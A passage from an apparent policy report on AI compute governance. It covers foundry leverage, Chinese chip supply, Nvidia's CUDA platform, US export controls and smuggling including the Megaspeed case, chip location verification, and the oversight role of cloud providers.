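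TSMC is also building factories abroad, which spreads production without creating a competitor. Its Arizona plant made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the dies had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A country can therefore have an advanced foundry and still depend on Taiwan to package the chips.

If Samsung, Intel or Rapidus took half of TSMC's AI business, the United States would keep most of its leverage. All three use American equipment and design software, so the foreign direct product rule applies to them, and they are based in the United States or allied countries. Taiwan would lose leverage, because its refusal to supply a customer would matter less.

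Enforcement would be somewhat harder with several foundries than with one. If each foundry catches 90 per cent of disguised orders, a smuggler who can approach only one has a 10 per cent chance of getting an order accepted. With three foundries to try, that chance rises to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), assuming their checks fail independently. The foundries could reduce it by sharing the names of customers they have refused, or by reporting them to BIS.

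### A separate Chinese chain

Chinese foundries could supply the customers that Washington wants to cut off. SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion in the second quarter, up 20 per cent from the previous quarter, and its market share of 5.4 per cent is now close to Samsung's.

These figures provide little information about AI processors. The growth came from computer makers stocking up early, memory-related orders, networking chips for servers and the smaller chips that surround an AI processor. SMIC's gross margin was 24.56 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent at TSMC a quarter later. Poor yields may explain part of that gap, but SMIC also sells many more old, cheap chips, so the margins are not enough to work out how many good AI dies it gets from a wafer.

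SMIC can use multipatterning to make 7 nm chips that Huawei can use, but the number of machines it has and the number of good dies it gets from each wafer limit its output. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that US controls still keep China's total AI computing power substantially below America's, and that China's ability to compete on scale will depend on a fully self-sufficient supply chain for AI chips.

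A Chinese supply chain for AI chips also needs high-bandwidth memory, because without it even a foundry with excellent yields would produce few useful accelerators. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of this memory to China, which made the Chinese memory company CXMT much more important. CXMT makes ordinary memory and has been working towards the stacked, high-bandwidth kind. Huawei said in 2025 that its next AI chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

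BIS had trouble defining the memory factories it wanted to cover. In December 2024 it set limits on cell size and density taken from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later it loosened both, after finding that actual factories did not match the roadmap's theoretical figures. It raised the maximum cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, which brought in factories that the first version had missed.

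The United States is also discouraging its own suppliers from using the Chinese supply chain. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports that a February 2026 proposal would bar federal agencies from buying products with chips from SMIC, CXMT or the memory company YMTC. This may limit the three companies' sales abroad, but it would not stop Huawei from using them in China, where a working alternative would end the leverage over AI chips.

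### What Taiwan can do

Taiwan has its own legal powers over TSMC. Companies need a government permit to export strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations its companies need a permit to supply. An amendment to its industrial innovation law that year strengthened the government's power to refuse investments abroad on security grounds. Officials have said they will keep TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan and let its foreign plants use older ones.

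In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, after South Africa asked for talks. The episode shows that Taiwan is willing to threaten to restrict chip exports in a diplomatic dispute, though South Africa buys few advanced chips and could do little in return.

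Taiwan could hardly treat the United States in the same way. American companies are TSMC's largest customers, TSMC's factories need American tools, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. The Dutch government was in a similar position over ASML, with less at stake. Rhodium Group argues more broadly that the strength of the United States and its partners in chips comes from mutual dependence. Taiwan could do enormous damage by stopping exports, but would be among the first to suffer.

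### The six questions applied to foundries, packaging and memory

1. The value of a foundry to one customer depends very little on what other customers choose. More customers attract more ready-made blocks and speed up learning, but a good rival could win a single large designer at once.

2. A designer can use two foundries for different products. Making the same chip at both means paying for two layouts. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory can multi-home more easily because of the common standard, although customised base dies are making this harder.

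3. One designer can leave alone. A new foundry does need enough orders to learn from, and a few large technology companies or a determined government could provide them.

4. An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, followed by more years of reducing defects. Samsung and Intel already have such factories and still trail TSMC. SMIC's 7 nm production means that China has a partial substitute now, with volume as its main weakness.

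5. A foundry can refuse each order, and it knows the customer, the process, the die's area and the quantity. If it also does the packaging, it knows the transistor count and whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory. It cannot see what anyone computes on the chip afterwards.

6. Taiwan licenses TSMC's exports, and South Korea has authority over Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States reaches all of them through its equipment and software, and it governs Intel and Micron directly. China commands SMIC and CXMT, which have little reason to enforce an American rule against Chinese customers.

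## AI chips and the CUDA software standard

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, and Akimitsu puts its market share at 86 per cent. It has this share because rivals need years of expensive engineering to match its chips, and because programmers have spent almost twenty years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA is the closest thing in AI hardware to a standard that users keep because other users have it. But large customers, who buy most of the chips, can switch away from CUDA much more easily than small ones can. Governments get their leverage from the chips, because customs officers can stop them at the border, which they can't do with downloaded software.

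### What CUDA does

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple processing units that do the same calculation on different numbers at once. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use these units for work other than graphics. It has three main parts:

1. A programming language based on C++, in which developers write kernels, short programs that thousands of units run together.
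2. A compiler, which turns each kernel into instructions for a particular Nvidia chip.
3. Libraries of ready-made kernels for common jobs, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing data between chips.

Most AI developers never write a kernel. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created, and PyTorch calls the kernel libraries for them. The model's speed still depends on the kernels. A good kernel divides the work into blocks that fit the chip's small, fast memory and keep all the processing units busy. Another company's chip has a different amount of memory and number of units, so a directly translated kernel may run correctly but slowly.

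CUDA is free, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips, and its licence forbids users from decompiling its output to run it on other hardware. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in graphics processors, paid a developer for about two years to build ZLUDA, which ran unmodified CUDA programs on AMD chips. AMD stopped funding the work in early 2024 and later asked the developer to take the code down. He then restarted the project with another sponsor.

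### Why developers and buyers choose the same chip

If 86 of every 100 potential users have Nvidia chips and 14 have AMD chips, a developer who can afford to support only one will write for Nvidia. The next buyer then finds more software for Nvidia's chips and has another reason to choose them. AMD has to write the missing software itself or wait for a developer who thinks 14 more users justify the extra work.

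Rival chipmakers have to either stay compatible with CUDA or build a separate platform. AMD's platform, ROCm, stays close to CUDA. Its language copies most CUDA commands almost word for word, and a free tool converts existing code. But AMD has to keep up with every change Nvidia makes. Google built its own system for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which most researchers program through a library called JAX. Huawei also has a separate platform, CANN.

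Chip buyers differ greatly in size, unlike the 100 equal users in the first section's adoption example, none of whom could gain by leaving alone. The cost of moving software to a new chip is roughly fixed, while the saving grows with the number of chips, so a large enough buyer could gain by switching alone. In an invented example, a rival chip does the same work for 30 per cent less, and moving and maintaining the software costs $50 million a year. Switching then saves money for any company that spends more than about $167 million a year on chips (50 / 0.3). A company that spends $5 billion gains $1.45 billion a year, and one that spends $5 million loses $48.5 million.

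Companies far above such a threshold hold much of the market. Five technology companies spent a combined total of more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Each can hire its own kernel writers and doesn't have to wait for a start-up or a university to act first.

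A chipmaker can also pay a large customer to switch. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. In return AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each as it meets targets. Liebowitz and Margolis had this kind of contract in mind, though few buyers could have obtained one so large.

### Who has left, and how hard it was

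| Chip | Software | Use on a large scale |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | ROCm | Meta served its largest Llama 3.1 model on these chips |
| Google TPU | JAX | Google trained Gemini 3 on them |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | Amazon built a cluster of nearly 500,000 for Anthropic in 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend | CANN | Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 |

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, shows that a company can train a frontier model without Nvidia. Few companies could do the same, because Google has used its own TPUs since 2015 and designs the chip, the compiler and the model together.

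Anthropic is better evidence about ordinary customers because it buys chips from others. It uses Nvidia GPUs, Trainium and TPUs, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs. A developer of that size can therefore use several kinds of chip, but this takes extra engineering. Anthropic's engineers have written their own kernels for Trainium, which customers with ordinary models on Nvidia chips usually don't have to do.

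Less prepared buyers have had more trouble. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X and reported in December 2024 that bugs made the public software nearly unusable for training without help from AMD's engineers. AMD has since improved the software a good deal. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek kept the Huawei chips for running the model, which is easier because the work is more uniform and needs less communication between chips.

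Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia chips supplied over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. This is well below the 86 per cent in Akimitsu's paper, but the two figures measure different things. Part of the gap probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which a count of chips for sale would leave out.

### How good the gateways are

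A model written in PyTorch can run on any chip whose maker has supplied the kernels. Developers can write some of the remaining kernels in Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021. They write each kernel once, and Triton's compiler adapts it to Nvidia or AMD hardware.

Small gaps in software support for a rival chip can slow a whole job considerably. Suppose the chip runs 95 per cent of a model's work at full speed, but the other 5 per cent needs a kernel that nobody has tuned and takes 20 times as long. The total time is 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, so the job takes nearly twice as long. If only 1 per cent of the work is slow, the job takes 19 per cent longer. Models that use common operations now move to other chips fairly easily, but researchers who invent new operations tend to write the first fast version in CUDA, and owners of other chips get it later.

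Rivals have a strong interest in closing the gaps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run well on TPUs, so that customers would not have to learn JAX. AI coding models should also help, because translating a kernel is tedious but easy to check. The new version must produce the same numbers as the original, and timing it shows whether it is fast enough. CUDA's hold should therefore weaken faster than Nvidia's lead in chip design.

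### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The US Commerce Department has restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022. It rates a chip by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
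| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Not permitted |

The first rule covered chips that had both a score of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower links but all the processing power of an H100. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for links and added lower thresholds. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The score also understates what the H20 can do, because the chip reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can produce a model's answers.

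The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In April 2025, the Trump administration had begun requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. The administration changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China in exchange for licences.

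In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. A January 2026 rule let officials review export applications for the H200 and similar AMD chips case by case. The rule also protects American customers' supplies and limits the total processing power of each product a company ships to China to half of what it sells in the United States.

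Congress may now write part of this policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence act, as Faisal reports. It had not become law by early December. The plan dates from the summer, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection in July.

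### Whether selling chips keeps China on CUDA

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States gains when other countries build AI on American technology, and he lists this first among his principles in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more bluntly in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia chips, they will write software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei's CANN software will gain the developers it lacks.

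Opponents of the sales reply that the chips are useful to China's AI companies and armed forces now, whatever happens to CUDA later. The disagreement depends on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. Suppose Chinese customers want 1,000 units of computing power and domestic factories can make 300. A ban leaves them with 300. If Nvidia is allowed to sell them 500, they have 800, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Nvidia takes business from Huawei only once domestic output passes 500.

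The 2025 figures look more like the start of this example than the end. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024. Each H20 is much weaker than Huawei's best chip, but Huawei still could not have met the demand. Limits on foundry output and high-bandwidth memory continue to restrict its production.

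Some evidence supports Nvidia's position. In August 2025, four months after Washington stopped unrestricted sales of the H20, Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code. Chinese developers also began preparing new models to run on Ascend chips from the day the models were released. A platform improves when its users report problems, and the controls have given CANN more users. However, Huawei had launched both Ascend and CANN by 2019, when other Chinese companies could still buy any Nvidia chip.

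The Chinese government's conduct is harder for Nvidia to explain. In July 2025, soon after Washington reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Washington had by then been offering H20 licences for months, so its permission was not enough to keep Nvidia in that market. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told agents not to bring in H200s, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies.

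On this evidence, selling chips to China adds to its computing power for the next few years but has little effect on whether its developers stay with CUDA, because Beijing can order the largest ones to stop using it. The argument for selling is stronger in South-East Asia or the Gulf, where no government wants to force a change of platform and Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

It is also unclear what rule the United States could enforce through CUDA if Chinese developers kept using it. Nvidia could withhold new versions, but the old ones would keep working. Dependence on CUDA would make a later chip ban more damaging to those developers, but this would give the United States an advantage only if it eventually imposed a ban.

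### How many chips have reached China anyway

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The most careful estimate for a single year comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies heavily on press reports of particular deals and on judgement about how many others went unnoticed.

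The dollar value of smuggled chips gives a rough check on their number. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that is 25,000 chips in a quarter, or 100,000 a year at the same pace. This estimate could be too high because black-market prices are higher, or too low because the newspaper almost certainly missed some deals.

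Prosecutors allege trade on a similar scale. The US Department of Justice (2026) said in November that it had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. At $40,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips. These are allegations, and only from cases that investigators noticed, so they don't establish a minimum or a maximum for the whole trade.

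Even 140,000 chips a year is a good deal fewer than China could buy if sales were unrestricted. The controls seem to have made Nvidia's best chips scarce and expensive there without keeping them out.

### Megaspeed

The main test of enforcement is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. US officials suspect that it diverted some of the chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

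A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

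Nvidia's defence is that the government never formally told it to stop. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. A spokesperson called the June block voluntary, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). That describes the law fairly, but Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records.

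#### Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026, newspapers reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive on 12 November. The board reinstated him unanimously on 23 November, and he has run the company since. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board information that left it confident his return posed no security risk, and that independent directors would continue to investigate. President Trump said the government had no evidence that he had acted unlawfully (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

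#### What he told Congress

House members questioned Huang under oath on 1 December. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, but he now said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it stopped selling. The committee's Republican majority, which is plainly hostile to Huang, wrote that summary, but the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, also said that Huang had admitted some diversion.

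Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he said he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. If he remembered the year correctly, he knew of the investigation at least five months before the block.

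In his written testimony, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements are about what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed sent thousands of chips to China. He also denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information.

#### What nobody has proved

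Prosecutors have not shown in court that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the public evidence does not establish how many might be missing. There is also no proof that Nvidia knew of any diversion, or that its relationship with Megaspeed affected its sales. No charges in the case were public as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The 17 people the Justice Department has charged are defendants in other investigations.

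The US government's conduct is also in question. Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for every "is informed" letter it has issued since January 2025, which should show whether the department warned Nvidia. His committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" from the US authorities when it asked in September 2025 for help with its own inquiry.

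Whatever the investigators find, the case shows that chips are harder to control after a sale than lithography machines. ASML's customers need its engineers for years after a purchase, while Nvidia's customers can run their GPUs without Nvidia's engineers. Nvidia therefore cannot use service visits to check where its chips are, and it loses most of its power over a buyer on delivery.

### Chips that report where they are

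Several proposals would restore some of that power. In the simplest, a chip proves that it is near a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip with a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) argues that some existing chips could do this with a software update. The method works only if the chip's owner cannot copy the key.

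In a more intrusive design, the chip's built-in software would require a signed licence for a certain amount of computing, and would slow or stop the chip when the licence ran out. The regulator would need to know whether the chip's registered owner still qualified for a new licence, but not where the chip was.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, deals only with location. As drafted, it would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, which is the toughest option. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, but the bill had not passed by early December, and no US law yet requires a chip to report its location.

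The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But his account is plausible, because Nvidia already offers monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, that Huang described to the Senate as a tool against smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, so it is least likely to be running on smuggled chips.

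A serious objection to the licence design is that a stolen signing key or a flaw in the check could let an attacker shut down data centres around the world. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". The objection is weaker against a location check that cannot turn anything off, although a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to a spy.

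The industry also fears losing customers, and the fear has some basis. China's regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. A Malaysian or Emirati data centre might also prefer a chip without location tracking, but it has few alternatives at present, since AMD would face the same law and Huawei makes too few chips. American chipmakers would lose fewer buyers if Congress imposed the requirement now than if it waited until Chinese production had grown. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using a chip remotely from another country, so cloud companies would have to identify those users.

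### The six questions applied to chips and to CUDA

1. The value of a chip to one buyer depends on other buyers mainly through software. A perfect copy of Nvidia's chip that ran CUDA would find customers immediately. CUDA itself depends heavily on what others choose, because its main attraction is the code that other people have written for it.

2. A large company can use chips from several makers, and several do. Using several software platforms costs more, since each needs its own tuned kernels. PyTorch is a good gateway for standard models and a poor one for new kinds of operation.

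3. One large buyer can leave Nvidia alone. Small developers mostly have to wait until someone else has moved the libraries they need. The Chinese government can order its companies to switch together, and it has already discouraged them from buying Nvidia's chips.

4. American buyers already have substitutes for the chip from AMD, Google and Amazon. China has Huawei's, in numbers that its foundries and memory makers limit, and that shortage will probably take years to end. Replacing CUDA takes one well-funded company perhaps a few years of engineering, and coding models are making the work cheaper.

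5. Nvidia can refuse a sale and knows its direct customer. After delivery it cannot see where a chip is or what it computes unless the customer agrees to monitoring. CUDA gives it no more control, because a downloaded copy keeps working, and the software does not ask what a model is for.

6. The United States governs Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and Taiwan licenses exports of the chips that TSMC makes. Singapore and other countries that host data centres control access to the buildings. China commands Huawei and can keep foreign chips out. For software, US law reaches Nvidia, but PyTorch and Triton are open source, and no government can take back the copies.

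## Cloud computing

A chipmaker loses most of its power over a buyer on delivery, but a cloud provider keeps the chips and rents out time on them. It can close an account in minutes, and its bills record how many chips each customer used and for how long. A government can therefore apply a rule to the use of AI chips more easily in cloud computing than in any of the hardware layers. But cloud computing has no single coordination point. Three American companies take about 61 per cent of worldwide revenue, large AI developers rent from several providers at once, and newer providers are growing quickly.

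### What a provider can see

To train a model in the cloud, a developer requests a number of chips with fast links between them, uploads code and data, and pays by the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information this produces by how easily a customer could disguise it. The paper draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with the companies.

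| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, number, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running more slowly |
| Machine activity | How busy the chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, by running more slowly |
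| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Already hidden |

Billing records are especially useful because they show the most computation a customer could have used for training. For example, a company that rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days cannot have used more than about 10²⁶ operations, because each chip does at most 989 trillion operations a second and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. Training usually reaches perhaps 40 per cent of a chip's top speed, so the true figure would be about 4 × 10²⁵. A regulator interested only in runs above 10²⁶ could ignore nearly every cloud customer without looking at their data.

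Activity records help show what kind of work the chips did. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model that answers the public's questions exchanges data with the internet all day. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster could identify the type of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy.

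Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' jobs vary more than these test jobs did, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were frontier training runs, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. The provider would have to ask customers for explanations before it reported anyone.

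Cloud providers build their systems so that they cannot read customers' code and data. They therefore do not know what a customer's model can do, what data it was trained on or why the customer wants it. Confidential computing may eventually help. It uses hardware that hides data from the provider during a calculation and can certify which program ran, so a customer could prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

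### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, in four roles. Securers would protect customers' models from theft. Record keepers would record who used how much computing power. Verifiers would check customers' identities and compare their use with what they declared. Enforcers would restrict or close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering, and far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than there are banks.

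In a country that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the scheme might work like this:

1. A customer asks for enough chips to reach the threshold. The provider finds out who owns the company and what it plans to do.
2. The customer shows that it has notified the government, or declares that it will train several smaller models instead.
3. The provider compares the declaration with the chip-hours and traffic it records.
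4. If they do not match, the provider asks for an explanation and, if necessary, tells the regulator.
5. The provider slows or stops the work if the law requires it.

Most of this needs no new technology. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, and think identity checks would work for the few customers who rent on this scale. Security is weaker, since ordinary precautions would probably stop an opportunistic thief but not a state-backed hacking group. Providers also cannot switch off a particular model without looking inside the customer's account.

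The proposal builds on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which recommended identity checks to warn the US government of AI advances and allow narrower controls. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, by Heim and Egan, compared such controls with chip export limits, which do not directly control where a chip goes after its first destination. By contrast, a cloud provider can keep refusing customers from a particular country for as long as it owns the chip.

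Privacy is the most obvious objection. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the scheme would raise serious problems under the US Constitution if it required access to encrypted customer data or forced providers to build a way to decrypt it. This objection matters a good deal for checks on training data, but less for a rule based on bills and identity documents, which providers keep anyway.

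A more awkward problem is that some providers develop AI themselves. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so under this scheme it would check its own declarations. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a sale, which formally closes the loophole, but a government would probably still want its own inspectors at such companies.

### Who owns the machines

| Provider | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
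|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | Not in the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Not in the top ten | 2% |

The figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, as reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The three leaders' combined share rose from 61 to 63 per cent over the two years to autumn 2025, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen to about 61 per cent. Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud equals the sum of the squares of the leaders' 2025 shares, and the same sum for 2026 is 1,293.

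Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39 per cent in that year, but it lost three points of market share because the whole market grew by 55 per cent, to $168 billion a quarter. Some of the growth went to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, has 2 per cent of the market. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to its rival Lambda in 2026.

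Some of these companies will not last. They borrow heavily to build each site long before it earns anything, and some of the money comes from their own suppliers. If lenders cut back, larger companies will probably buy several of them, which would leave a regulator with fewer providers to deal with.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

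Alibaba leads China's market for AI cloud services. It took 42 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, more than twice the share of ByteDance's Volcano Engine in second place, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Alibaba also plans its first data centres in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, according to Ma's *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. These would give foreign customers a supplier that is not under US government control. However, US rules restrict exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, so Alibaba may struggle to offer the best hardware.

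### What it costs to leave

Gambacorta and Shreeti name three obstacles to switching cloud providers: fees for moving data out, software that works on only one provider's system, and bundles that tie cloud services to other products. These obstacles affect ordinary companies much more than AI developers.

Amazon's list price for moving large amounts of data out of its cloud is about 5 cents a gigabyte, so moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs roughly $50,000. An AI developer that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each spends that much in two and a half hours. A company that stores the same petabyte and does little computing might pay $20,000 a month, so the fee would equal two and a half months of its bill. The company may also have built its payroll and customer record systems on the provider's own database, and rewriting them can cost far more than moving the data.

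Large AI developers already use several cloud providers. Gambacorta and Shreeti described OpenAI as bound to Microsoft's cloud, but by April 2026 Epoch AI listed Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of computing power. Anthropic relied mostly on Google and Amazon before its deals with Nscale and Lambda. Developers package their programs in containers, a standard format that runs on any provider's machines, which makes it easier to move between providers. Most of the remaining work in moving comes from differences between chips.

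Companies also do not have to rent computing from a cloud provider. In 2025 they ran 36 per cent of their computing work in the cloud and the same share on their own premises, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

The market is concentrated because data centres are expensive and large companies get better terms on chips and electricity. It has not tipped to a single provider because a customer gains little from others using the same one. Amazon benefits from some weak network effects, since more engineers learn its tools and more software companies support them. But a developer who needs 20,000 chips by a certain date will use any provider that has them. This helped SpaceX go from outside the top ten to 3 per cent of the market, as did its purchase of xAI.

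### American rules on who may rent

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from Trump in 2021 on identity checks and one from Biden in 2023 that added the training reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in place, but it never covered American customers, and no final rule appears to have followed.

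The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, best known for its caps on chip exports, would also have controlled where cloud companies could build. An American provider with general approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least 75 per cent in the United States and 18 close allies combined. It could have put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, and said it would have burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by treating them as second-tier.

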